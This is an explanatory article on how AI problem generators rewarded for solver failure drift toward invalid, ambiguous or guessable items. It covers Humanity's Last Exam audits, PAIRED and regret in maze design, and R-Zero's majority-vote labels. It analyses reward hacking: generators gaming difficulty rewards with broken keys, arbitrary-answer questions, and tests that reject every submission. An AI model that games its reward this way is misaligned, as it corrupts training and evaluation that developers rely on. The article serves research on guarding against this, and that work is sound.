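# Degenerate problems from generators rewarded for difficulty, and the guardrails used against them

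## How generators are rewarded for hard problems, and what can go wrong

A problem generator is a program, now usually a large language model, that writes tasks for training and testing other AI systems. Research papers also call it a challenger, proposer, conjecturer or setter. In many systems, developers also use feedback to shape the generator, whose score rises when the model attempting its problems, the solver, gets them wrong. Failures are easy to count but don't reliably measure difficulty, because a solver also fails problems that have no answer, have a wrong answer key, or are so convoluted that nobody would care to have them solved.

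Developers automate problem writing because good problems are expensive to produce and do not stay hard for long. Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models with 2,500 public academic questions, drew on nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions and a prize pool of $500,000, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's o1 answered 8.0% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5, which came out after the exam's release, answered 25.3%. Leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test across many subjects.

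Training uses up problems even faster. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever set the successful attempts apart from the failed ones. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. So a problem is informative only near the edge of what the model can currently do. That edge moves during training, so a fixed collection of problems becomes less useful, but a generator could in principle keep producing new ones at the right difficulty.

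### The loop

Each round starts with the generator writing an item, which consists of a problem statement and usually a reference answer or a checking program such as a set of unit tests. The solver makes several independent attempts at it, say eight. A grader checks each attempt against the reference, and the share it judges correct is the pass rate, written p. A formula turns p into a difficulty reward, which the developer uses to change what the generator produces. The solver often trains on the same items, so a type of problem that earned a high reward early in a run may earn almost nothing later.

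The measured p is only an estimate. A solver that gets an item right 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), so an item with no correct attempts is often one the solver can occasionally solve.

Developers apply the reward in three ways. With reinforcement learning, they adjust the generator's weights so that items like the high-scoring ones become more probable. With prompt revision, a person or a second model looks at which items scored well and rewrites the generator's instructions, leaving the weights unchanged. With plain selection, developers collect a large batch and keep only the top scorers, without changing the generator. Keeping one item in N can make any given kind of item at most N times as common as it was before. Reinforcement learning and prompt revision don't have this limit because they change what the generator writes, and can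 lead it to write kinds of item that it would hardly ever have produced originally.

### Three families of difficulty reward

The plainest formula is

R = 1 − p.

An item that the solver always gets right earns 0, and one that it never gets right earns 1.

Other developers pay most for middling difficulty, on the grounds that this is where a solver learns. A typical formula is

R = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

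which equals 1 at p = 1/2 and falls in straight lines to 0 at either end. The curve 4p(1 − p) does much the same more smoothly; it is proportional to the variance of the solver's results. A cruder relative keeps 1 − p but pays nothing when p = 0.

The third family needs two solvers, one stronger than the other, and pays for the difference between them, the weak–strong gap:

G = p(strong) − p(weak).

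Regret, an older objective from research on machine-designed mazes, has the same form, with the best achievable result in place of the strong solver's.

The table below works out all three for six invented items. The first two rewards use the weak solver's pass rate.

| Item | p, weak | p, strong | 1 − p | 1 − 2\|p − 1/2\| | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and hard | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
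| Sound, beyond both solvers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer key | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, both solvers split evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, key matches the strong solver's usual reading | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sound problem that neither solver can solve and the problem with the wrong answer key get the same score under every reward. No other formula based on pass rates would separate them, because their pass rates are identical. The reward for middling pass rates is highest for a question with two equally good readings. The reward for the gap between the solvers' pass rates is larger for an ambiguous question that happens to suit the strong solver than for the sound, hard problem.

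### Valid, hard and useful

A difficulty score can conflate validity, difficulty and usefulness, which don't always occur together. A valid problem is well posed, with a determinate answer and a correct reference answer or check, regardless of who attempts it. How difficult a valid problem is depends on the solver. Usefulness depends on the purpose. A training problem is useful if practice on it carries over to other problems, and a test problem is useful if it separates better solvers from worse ones in some ability that matters. Multiplying two 60-digit numbers without a calculator is a valid problem and a hard one for a language model, but training on a thousand such problems would teach it little except multiplication.

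A low pass rate shows only that the solver's answers disagree with the reference. The reason may be any of the three. A degenerate item is one that scores well on the difficulty reward but is either invalid or valid but useless.

Invalid items are the most familiar kind of degenerate problem. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026), an audit and repair of Humanity's Last Exam, describes a chemistry question whose premises gave wrong molecular masses, so no solution could satisfy its conditions. Another item concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft when the two models are the same. The answer key gave a rate below 1 because of tiny numerical differences between operations on the graphics chip, but the correct answer is exactly 1.

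Ambiguity is harder to spot, since the reference answer may be defensible. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics reasoning, describes a question on metal fatigue that requires a figure for the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that picks it gets no credit.

Overlong or contrived items have correct answers but aren't worth solving. They are hard because they are long, or because they have more conditions than the solver can keep track of. Trivial or empty items contain no real task. One example is a statement that reduces to "a number equals itself" under a layer of notation, and another is a prompt with no question in it. Such items can earn a reward when the notation makes the solver fail or when the grader mishandles a blank.

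Finally, a problem may corrupt the measurement of its difficulty. Its text might instruct the solver to answer wrongly, or its checking program might reject every submission. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ranks exploits on a four-level scale, from padding an answer to impress a judge to rewriting the tests. A generator can reach the last level more easily because it often has to write the tests anyway.

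### A thousand items

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, of which 20 are invalid. The solver never gets the invalid items right, and it gets all but ten of the valid ones right at least once. A 2% defect rate is good for a generator.

The developer wants hard problems, so they keep only the 30 items that went unsolved. Of these, 20 are invalid, which means two-thirds of the kept set is invalid before any training has happened.

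Before filtering, the odds that an item is invalid are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An invalid item is certain to go unsolved, while a valid one has a 10 in 980 chance, so by Bayes' rule an unsolved result multiplies the odds by 98, to 2 to 1. The filter kept about one item in 33 and made invalid items about 33 times as common, which is the largest increase possible when keeping that fraction. A better solver would raise the invalid share further. If it could solve eight of the ten hard valid items, the unsolved set would hold 20 invalid items and two valid ones, so 91% of it would be invalid.

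Real tests show similar proportions. Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The answer key was wrong for 63 questions, which is about 1.2% of the questions they ran but 91% of the disputed ones. A developer who searched MMLU in late 2026 for questions the best models still get wrong would mostly find questions with wrong answer keys.

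If the developer trains the generator with 1 − p as the reward instead of only filtering its output, all 30 unsolved items receive a reward of 1, while a sound item that the solver gets right six times in ten receives 0.4. Each update makes items like the unsolved ones more probable and other items less probable. This changes everything the generator writes from then on, whereas the filter affected only which items the developer kept.

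If training only reweighted these same 1,000 items, the output would drift to the two-to-one mixture and stay there, because each of the ten hard valid items earns the same reward as each of the twenty broken ones. The rewards are unlikely to stay equal, because the solver is usually training too. As it learns to solve the hard valid items, their reward falls, while a problem with no answer still earns 1. Breaking a problem is also far easier than making it harder, since deleting one necessary condition is enough in any subject. Once updates have reinforced that habit, it spreads to topics where the generator had been writing sound questions. The eventual result is collapse, a lasting fall in the quality of the items or in the solver's true accuracy.

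The general principle is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues express it with a true objective r\*, which nobody can observe directly, and a measurable proxy r̃, which training optimises instead. For a generator rewarded for difficulty, r̃ might be 1 − p and r\* the item's value for training or testing. The two tend to rise together under weak optimisation, but strong optimisation reaches unusual outputs that score well on the proxy and not on the true objective. Wang and colleagues use Joar Skalse and co-authors' definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. People more commonly use the term loosely, for any rise in the measured reward that does not achieve what the reward was for. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example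 from grading. A response that names Paris as the capital of France but adds that Paris is in Asia still gets full marks, because the marking scheme checks only the name of the capital.

### Paying nothing for unsolved items

An obvious fix is to give no reward for items that nobody solves. The twenty broken items then receive zero reward under 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, or under 1 − p with the reward set to zero at p = 0. But the generator now has an incentive to produce items that the solver sometimes gets right for reasons unrelated to skill.

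Under the second of those rules, a generator can get a high reward for a multiple-choice question with four options and an arbitrary key. The solver can only guess, so each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4. With eight attempts per item, the expected reward for an item with success probability q is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸. For q = 1/4 this is about 0.65, very nearly the maximum for any item. A sound problem that the solver gets right 60% of the time has an expected reward of about 0.40. For a sound but hard problem, with a 5% success rate, it is about 0.29, because the solver usually fails all eight attempts and the reward is then zero. The meaningless question's expected reward is therefore more than twice that of the hard problem. A two-option question with an arbitrary key exploits the rule 1 − 2|p − 1/2| in the same way. Both exploits keep working as the solver improves, because practice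 does not help with guessing.

The weak–strong gap doesn't reward problems that can only be guessed, because both solvers have the same expected score on them. But as the table shows, anything that makes the strong solver agree with the key and the weak one disagree will widen the gap, including a quirk of interpretation that the strong solver shares with the key. The risk is greater when the strong solver, or a closely related model, also wrote the key. Some systems have no independent key and treat the solver's most frequent answer as correct (a majority-vote label), so p measures how consistent the solver is.

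Changing the formula is one kind of guardrail, a term that covers any rule, check, penalty or design choice meant to stop degenerate items. Another is a gate, which admits or rejects an item before the generator is rewarded for it or the item enters training. Many gates rely on a verifier, a program or model that checks whether the item is valid, separately from whether it is hard. Guardrails can reject valid items as well as let degenerate ones through. In the 1,000-item batch, a gate that requires at least one successful attempt removes all twenty broken items but also the ten hardest valid ones, which may be the ones the developer wanted most.

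### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented case of selecting questions for difficulty is Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were written by people rather than a generator. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed to answer it correctly. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Expert reviewers cut these to about 6,000 candidates, which supplied the 2,500 public questions and a private set held back to detect overfitting.

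To qualify, a multiple-choice question had to make the models do worse on average than random guessing. A good trap can produce that result, but so can a wrong answer key, and a wrong key does so more reliably as models improve, because a model that knows the right answer will keep choosing it and be marked wrong. The writers also optimised their questions to some extent, with $5,000 on offer for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. When a model got a question right by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged writers to change details such as the number of answer choices.

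Human reviewers were supposed to catch the errors, but *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that they did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than about five minutes. That is a lenient standard for questions that typically require graduate-level expertise. The difficulty check kept roughly one attempt in five. If 3% of the attempts had contained a fatal error, and all of those had defeated the models, about 16% of the questions that reached reviewers would have been fatally flawed. Nobody has published the error rate among the questions that the models answered correctly, so we can only guess how much selection raised the error rate.

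In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Using human review and AI analysis of the published literature, it estimated that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

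Phan and colleagues responded with their own reviews in a later version of their paper. They estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% across the exam and at about 18% on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count against a question. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must disagree before an answer is judged wrong. The methods also differed, since FutureHouse looked for conflict with the literature while Phan and colleagues looked for disagreement among experts. Even the lowest of these figures is large for a test on which o1 scored 8%. Phan and colleagues later started HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they revise in response to feedback.

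Physics looks similar. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* covers 99 questions that passed a filter for text-only problems with exact answers and several steps of reasoning, and finds that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Other questions, like the fatigue question, were ambiguous.

The largest re-examination so far is HLE-Verified, published by Alibaba and its Qwen model team in February 2026. It checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, sampled answers from leading models, and a final panel of internal experts. It passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the repaired questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which does not affect scoring. Where the answer itself was at fault, it was usually wrong, and only occasionally vague or incomplete.

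Models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the questions with a repaired statement or answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the whole original exam but only 14% on these questions. After the repairs, it scored 52% on them and 43% on the whole corrected exam. The questions had looked much harder than average but were easier than average once fixed, as one would expect if many of them had got into the exam because of their errors. The gain may be somewhat inflated because the auditors used model answers to help locate faults, which could have tilted some repairs towards what models tend to say, although human experts made the final decisions.

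In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on it.

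## Adversarially designed mazes that cannot be solved

Researchers met this problem years before language models were writing questions, when they were using reinforcement learning to train programs to control a character or a robot. They wanted a second program to design the practice environments, which the field calls levels. In a maze level, the generator places the walls, the start and the goal, and the solver has to find a route. A maze can be impossible to solve, but it can't have a wrong answer key, because the simulator registers whether the solver reached the goal.

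### Setting a task by doing it

One way to rule out impossible tasks is to make the generator perform each task first. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two programs, Alice and Bob, that took turns controlling the same character. Alice, the generator, moves around and changes things, then stops. Bob, the solver, must either undo what she did or repeat it after the environment resets. If Alice takes t(A) steps and Bob takes t(B), their rewards are

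R(Alice) = γ · max(0, t(B) − t(A)) and R(Bob) = −γ · t(B),

where γ is a scaling constant. Each episode has a fixed length, and when Bob fails, t(B) is whatever time Alice left him.

If an episode lasts 80 steps and Bob fails a task that took Alice 10 steps, she earns (80 − 10) − 10 = 60, before scaling by γ. If the task took her 30 steps, she earns only (80 − 30) − 30 = 20. Her best strategy is to set the quickest task that Bob cannot do, which discourages overlong tasks as well as impossible ones. In a grid world with a light switch and a locked door, Alice began by touching nothing, then set tasks involving one object, then two, then three. An Alice that moved at random never set tasks involving more than one object.

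The method works only where the environment can be reset or its changes reversed. It also did not stop Alice from becoming repetitive. Her reward depends on how hard each task is for Bob, with no bonus for variety. In an experiment with a simulated swimming worm, she mostly swam in one direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way.

### Why a generator rewarded for failure seals off the goal

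A generator that lays out a whole maze doesn't have to walk through it, so nothing guarantees that the maze can be solved. The obvious objective is to reward the generator with the negative of the solver's return (the total reward the solver collects in an episode). Researchers call this minimax training, and it is the maze version of 1 − p.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, explain why rewarding a generator for lowering the solver's score fails. In their mazes, the solver scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so the generator gets its best possible score from a maze with no path to the goal. Such mazes are also easy to make. The generator could place up to 50 walls, and two are enough to seal off a goal in a corner.

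### PAIRED and regret

Their alternative, PAIRED, adds a second solver. The generator's reward is the second solver's return minus the first solver's return on the same maze:

regret = U(second solver) − U(first solver).

Regret is the second solver's score minus the first solver's. If the maze has no path, both solvers score 0, so the regret is 0. If the second solver scores 0.8 and the first scores 0.1, the regret is 0.7. The generator and the second solver train to increase regret, while the first solver, the one the developer cares about, trains to reduce it. The weak–strong gap used for written questions is calculated the same way.

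Shorter routes give higher returns, so the second solver does best on simple mazes. The generator therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the first solver still fails, and it has to make harder mazes as the first solver improves.

Calculating true regret requires knowing the best achievable return, which is usually unknown, so the method uses the second solver's return instead. Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and second solver are jointly doing as well as they can, the first solver's worst-case regret is as small as possible. They acknowledge that training several programs against one another may never reach an equilibrium.

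In practice, both solvers make several attempts at each maze, and PAIRED subtracts the first solver's average return from the second solver's best. Dennis and colleagues found that this reduced noise, but it can also reward luck. If each solver reaches the goal half the time, the second has a 15/16 chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. Leaving aside the bonus for speed, the expected regret is then about 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44, even though the solvers are equally good.

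### What the experiments found

The mazes had 13 × 13 usable squares, and the solver could see only a 5 × 5 patch in front of it. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with a minimax generator and with random placement of walls, start and goal. They then tested the trained solvers on hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. On a test maze called Labyrinth, solvers trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for minimax and none for random mazes. On another, called Maze, PAIRED's solvers succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. During training, PAIRED's solvers learned to complete longer routes than the minimax solvers, whose routes were only about as long as those completed by solvers trained on random mazes.

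In a second experiment, the generator pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Dennis and colleagues first capped the generator's strength at a tenth of the robot's own, then raised the cap to full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the minimax generator drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's generator, under the same cap, left the task feasible.

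These results are better evidence for the argument about impossible levels than for PAIRED as a training method. Five runs is a small number, and random mazes later proved a much stronger competitor. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), a solver trained on random mazes completed a test labyrinth about half the time and averaged 76% over eight hand-designed mazes. A solver whose mazes came from a trained generator that laid out each one in advance averaged only 34%. That generator used a newer estimate of regret than PAIRED's, and Mead and colleagues attributed the poor result largely to a lack of variety in its mazes.

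### When the second solver fails too

PAIRED's protection against impossible mazes depends on the second solver finding a route. A solvable maze that neither solver completes earns 0, just like an impossible one. This matters most early in training, when the solvers are weak and many mazes may be impossible. If every maze earns 0, the generator gets no information about which changes would help.

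Dennis and colleagues seem to have run into this problem when they tried a generator that went through the grid square by square, choosing each time between a wall, the start, the goal and nothing. The solvers it trained could complete routes of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version they kept. They attribute this to the untrained generator producing mostly impossible mazes, so that neither solver could learn and the regret provided no signal. They recommend a design in which even random choices produce solvable levels.

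They also worried that the second solver might stop improving and limit how complex the mazes could become. So they tried replacing it with whichever member of a group of solvers did best on each maze. This trained worse solvers than the original method did, possibly because the generator could no longer coordinate with one fixed solver.

### Regret that learning cannot reduce

A generator that measures regret perfectly can still choose the wrong levels. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of either the left or the right arm, where the solver can't see it. A correct turn earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The solver can only guess, so its average reward across the two versions is at best 0, while a solver that knew where the goal was would always get 1. The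 regret is therefore 1.0, and practice can't lower it. Regret on the ordinary mazes in this example is at most 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret eventually produces only T-mazes, and the solver stops learning to navigate.

Beukman and colleagues tested this with exact regret, which ruled out estimation error. In one game, the solver had to pull the right one of 64 levers, and the level either showed or hid the answer. The stakes were ten times as large when the answer was hidden. Regret-based training used these levels almost exclusively, and the resulting solver failed even when it could see the answer. Their fix, ReMiDi, trains on the highest-regret levels for a while, then excludes any level that the solver cannot tell apart from those and moves on to the rest. A solver trained this way did as well as the standard one when the answer was hidden and was always right when the answer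 was visible. But ReMiDi requires knowing which levels look alike to the solver, which may be impractical outside small environments.

They designed these experiments to contain irreducible regret. They say it had not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, partly because those benchmarks used imperfect estimates of regret, which are less prone to it.

### What the usual regret scores track

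After PAIRED, the most successful methods stopped training the generator. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates levels at random and stores those with the highest estimated regret for further practice. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. These methods have no second solver, so they estimate regret from the solver's own record. One common score, MaxMC, is the best return the solver has ever had on a level minus the return it currently predicts. The other, positive value loss (PVL), averages how far results exceeded the solver's predictions, ignoring shortfalls. Impossible levels tend to score low on both.

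Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether these scores identify levels worth practising. They collected 2,500 levels from a robot-navigation simulator, spread evenly across solver success rates from 0% to 100%. MaxMC did not correlate with how much the solver could learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often it already succeeded. PVL was somewhat better but very noisy. PLR and ACCEL avoided impossible mazes, but the levels they stored during training were mostly ones the solver had already mastered, with average success rates between 84% and 97%.

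Their measure of what a solver can learn from a level, which they call learnability, is p(1 − p), a rescaled version of the reward for middling difficulty. It comes from earlier work by Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues. Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and so gives the solver something to reinforce, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The maximum score is 0.25, and the stored PLR and ACCEL levels averaged 0.01 to 0.02.

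Rutherford and colleagues built a method on this score, Sampling for Learnability (SFL). In the robot simulator, it tries the current solver on 5,000 random levels, trains on the 100 with the highest p(1 − p), and repeats the search every 50 updates. The chosen levels had an average score of 0.22. To compare methods, they tested each solver on 10,000 random solvable levels and looked at the ones where it did worst. All the methods had similar average success overall, but SFL did clearly better on its worst levels.

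Plain 1 − p matched SFL in the robot simulator when Rutherford and colleagues used it to select only from levels they knew to be solvable, but it did poorly when they used it to select from all levels, because the unsolvable ones scored highest. So 1 − p can work well if something else ensures that the levels are solvable. This is easy with a simulated floor plan, because a path-finding program can check every level, but an exact check is often infeasible in more complex environments.

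They also tested how much the shape of the p(1 − p) curve matters. Sampling uniformly from all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than SFL but still beat PLR and ACCEL in the robot simulator. Much of the benefit therefore comes from dropping levels that the agent always or never solves.

Rutherford and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. Like other rewards for moderate difficulty, their score is also high for tasks that require guessing, such as the T-maze, where a solver that guesses succeeds half the time.

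### Work in 2025 and 2026

Since then, researchers have extended the learnability score and found cases where it fails. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adapts it to tasks with graded results by using the spread of a solver's returns on a level, and gives less weight to levels whose average return is far from typical. This version beat the other methods tested on the game Craftax. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses p(1 − p) to choose its levels, citing the evidence against MaxMC and PVL. Other work, including *TRACED* (2025), has continued trying to improve estimates of regret.

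Mead and colleagues are in the second group. Their score is based on moments when a level goes worse than the solver expected, which hard levels tend to produce. But a solver can also overestimate how well it will do on an impossible level, which would then score highly, so they set the score to zero for any level the solver has never completed. They also trained a generator that builds the maze piece by piece as the solver explores it, so that the generator gets feedback on each part.

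They tested the methods on mazes where the solver must fetch a key to open a door. Few random mazes actually require the key, so useful practice is rare. Average success on the test mazes was:

| How the training mazes were chosen | Success |
|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 3% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 29% |
| Random | 52% |
| SFL, using p(1 − p) | 68% |
| PLR with the new score | 84% |
| New generator with the new score | 93% |

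With PLR, both usual regret scores did worse than random selection. Mead and colleagues suggest that SFL fell behind because p records only how an attempt ended, while their score uses the whole route. The new generator took almost four times as long to train as PLR.

The ranking changed again on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. On the first two test puzzles, the solver trained with SFL succeeded about 20% of the time, while the one trained with ACCEL and MaxMC succeeded almost every time. ACCEL with MaxMC was also the best method overall. Mead and colleagues think MaxMC did well because a large share of the remaining levels are already hard once impossible ones score zero. They also think it helped that ACCEL can add or remove one box at a time, which raises the difficulty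 gradually.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, also applied the learnability score from mazes to language models, using it to choose which questions a model should practise on when learning to reason. Across several models and datasets, this gave higher final accuracy than standard training and could reach it in a third of the training steps. The questions came from existing datasets, so no generator was rewarded for writing bad ones.

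## Maths questions with no correct answer

Unlike a maze, a maths question needs a reference answer, and nobody knows that answer yet when a language model has just invented the question. R-Zero chooses the answer by a vote among the solver's attempts. VHG (verifier-backed hard problem generation) requires the generator to write a solution with each problem, and rewards it only if a separate check accepts the pair.

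### R-Zero's voting loop

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to improve a model's reasoning without human-written questions or answers. They train one copy of a base model as the generator and another as the solver. The generator writes a question, and the solver, whose weights stay fixed at this stage, answers it ten times. The solver's most frequent answer becomes the label, and p is the share of answers that match it. The generator's reward for middling difficulty is 1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

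R-Zero adjusts this reward with two guardrails. Output without the required tags around the question earns 0. To discourage repetition, R-Zero groups the questions in each batch by how many word sequences they have in common. It then subtracts the fraction of the batch in a question's group from that question's reward, which can't fall below 0. The penalty is 0.1 for a group that makes up a tenth of the batch, and 1 if the whole batch consists of near-copies.

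After a few updates, the generator writes 8,000 new questions, and R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers match the label. The solver trains on these, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise, and the next round begins. Huang and colleagues intend the three-to-seven band partly as a quality check, because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or ill-posed. The label comes from the vote, although their prompt also asks the generator for its own final answer.

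### A question with two answers

Suppose the generator produces the question "How many ways can five people sit at a round table?" If seatings that differ only by a rotation count as the same, the answer is 4! = 24. If the chairs are distinct, it is 5! = 120. Suppose five of the solver's ten attempts answer 24 and the other five 120. Either number can become the label, p is 0.5, and the reward is 1 − 2|0.5 − 0.5| = 1, the maximum. Both calculations may be easy for the solver, and the question gets this reward only because it doesn't specify whether rotations count as different seatings.

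The table shows the reward for this and some other patterns of answers, before any repetition penalty.

| The solver's ten answers | p | Reward | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| Eight right, two slips | 0.8 | 0.4 | No |
| Two readings, five answers each | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Five with the same mistake, three right, two others | 0.5 | 1 | Yes, with a wrong label |
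| Ten different answers | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |

R-Zero has some protection against broken questions. A question that leaves out necessary information often produces scattered answers, so it gets a low reward and the filter discards it. The filter fails when the solver's answers cluster on two values, either because both are defensible or because the solver makes the same mistake in many attempts.

An exact 5–5 split is fairly unlikely. If the solver is equally likely to choose either reading on each attempt, the expected reward is about 0.75, and the question passes the filter 89% of the time. A sound question that the solver gets right half the time, with its errors scattered, has the same expected reward. A question with three equally likely readings has a higher expected reward, about 0.87, because no single answer is likely to get much more than half the votes. The reward therefore doesn't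 favour sound questions over ambiguous ones, and it somewhat favours very ambiguous ones.

The repetition penalty doesn't help much here because it compares wording. Questions that are ambiguous in the same way but about different subjects would avoid it.

### How often the labels were right

Huang and colleagues measured how often the majority-vote labels were correct for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. After each round, they took 200 of the generator's questions and treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. They used Google's Gemini in a separate check. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar test on the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, in which people verified and corrected every reference answer. The figures below from that test are for the version of their system closest to R-Zero.

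| Round | Checked by GPT-4o | Checked by Gemini | Checked by people (larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 83% |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | – |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | – |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | – |
| 5 | – | – | 65% |

All three checks show a steep fall in the share of correct labels, but their estimates differ. By the third round, the share was almost two-thirds according to GPT-4o and just under half according to Gemini. GPT-4o's figures are probably too high, because it is no longer a strong judge of competition maths and may make some of the same mistakes as the solver.

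A label can be wrong because the question is unsound or because the solver's majority vote picked a wrong answer to a sound question. Huang and colleagues argue that the questions got harder. The first-round solver matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of first-round questions but only 47% of third-round questions. An increase in ambiguous questions would produce the same decline, though, because GPT-4o and the solver would more often choose different readings. Nobody has separated the wrong labels on unsound questions from those on sound ones, so we don't know how many questions had no correct answer.

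The labels are likely to get worse as the generator gets better at producing difficult questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies majority voting on existing questions, without a generator, and finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. Training then reinforces a wrong majority, because it rewards the attempts that agree with it and gives nothing to the correct ones, so the wrong answer wins by more the next time. R-Zero adds a generator and rewards it most for questions where the vote is closest, which is where the label is least reliable.

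Huang and colleagues also tried using one model in both roles. The labels were worse from the start, with 63% correct as judged by Gemini, and this fell to 33% by the third round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

### The solver improved anyway

Despite this, R-Zero worked, at least for a while. Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average rose from 42.6% to 49.9% on seven maths benchmarks, and from 26.3% to 31.2% on three tests of general reasoning, although it had practised only on maths. A solver that practised on questions from an untrained generator reached 45.0% in maths, so much of the gain came from training the generator. The guardrails also helped. In a comparison on the same model, removing the repetition penalty lowered the maths average by about three points, while removing the filter lowered it by just under two points and the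 general reasoning average by more than four.

Other groups have reproduced the improvement, though not always its size. Wei and colleagues got results close to those already published for R-Zero on their own set of benchmarks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D2Evo*, reran the released code and found that nearly all the benefit came in the first round:

| Average on seven maths benchmarks | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
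|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.9% | 47.2% | 46.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.2% | 51.9% | 51.3% | 50.4% |

When they tried it on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average fell from 29.4% to 27.1%.

Huang and colleagues also saw a decline, but later. Their 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 49.1% in the third round and fell to 46.5% in the fourth, still above its starting score. Smaller models peaked sooner. This fits a wider pattern that the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes in training on majority votes, where performance can improve at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels.

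The evidence that bad labels caused the collapse is mixed. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving with 49% correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors are not the only cause, and perhaps not the main one. They suggest that a model training only on its own output may also lose variety and amplify its biases. However, these experiments can't rule out the possibility that small models tolerate label errors less well.

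### Repairs that keep the vote

Several later systems still take labels from the solver but try to reject doubtful questions. Wei and colleagues' DiagEvo rejects questions with close votes. It collects 12 answers to each question and keeps the question for training only if the leading answer has a quarter to three-quarters of the votes and at least 1.6 times as many as the runner-up, so a 7–5 split fails.

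This rule filters out many more ambiguous questions than the band alone, but not all of them. If the solver is equally likely to give either of two answers, the vote comes out 8–4 or 9–3 about 35% of the time, and the question gets through. The band alone would let it through 96% of the time. The rule also applies only to the solver's training data. The generator still receives R-Zero's reward, which is highest when the solver's answers split evenly.

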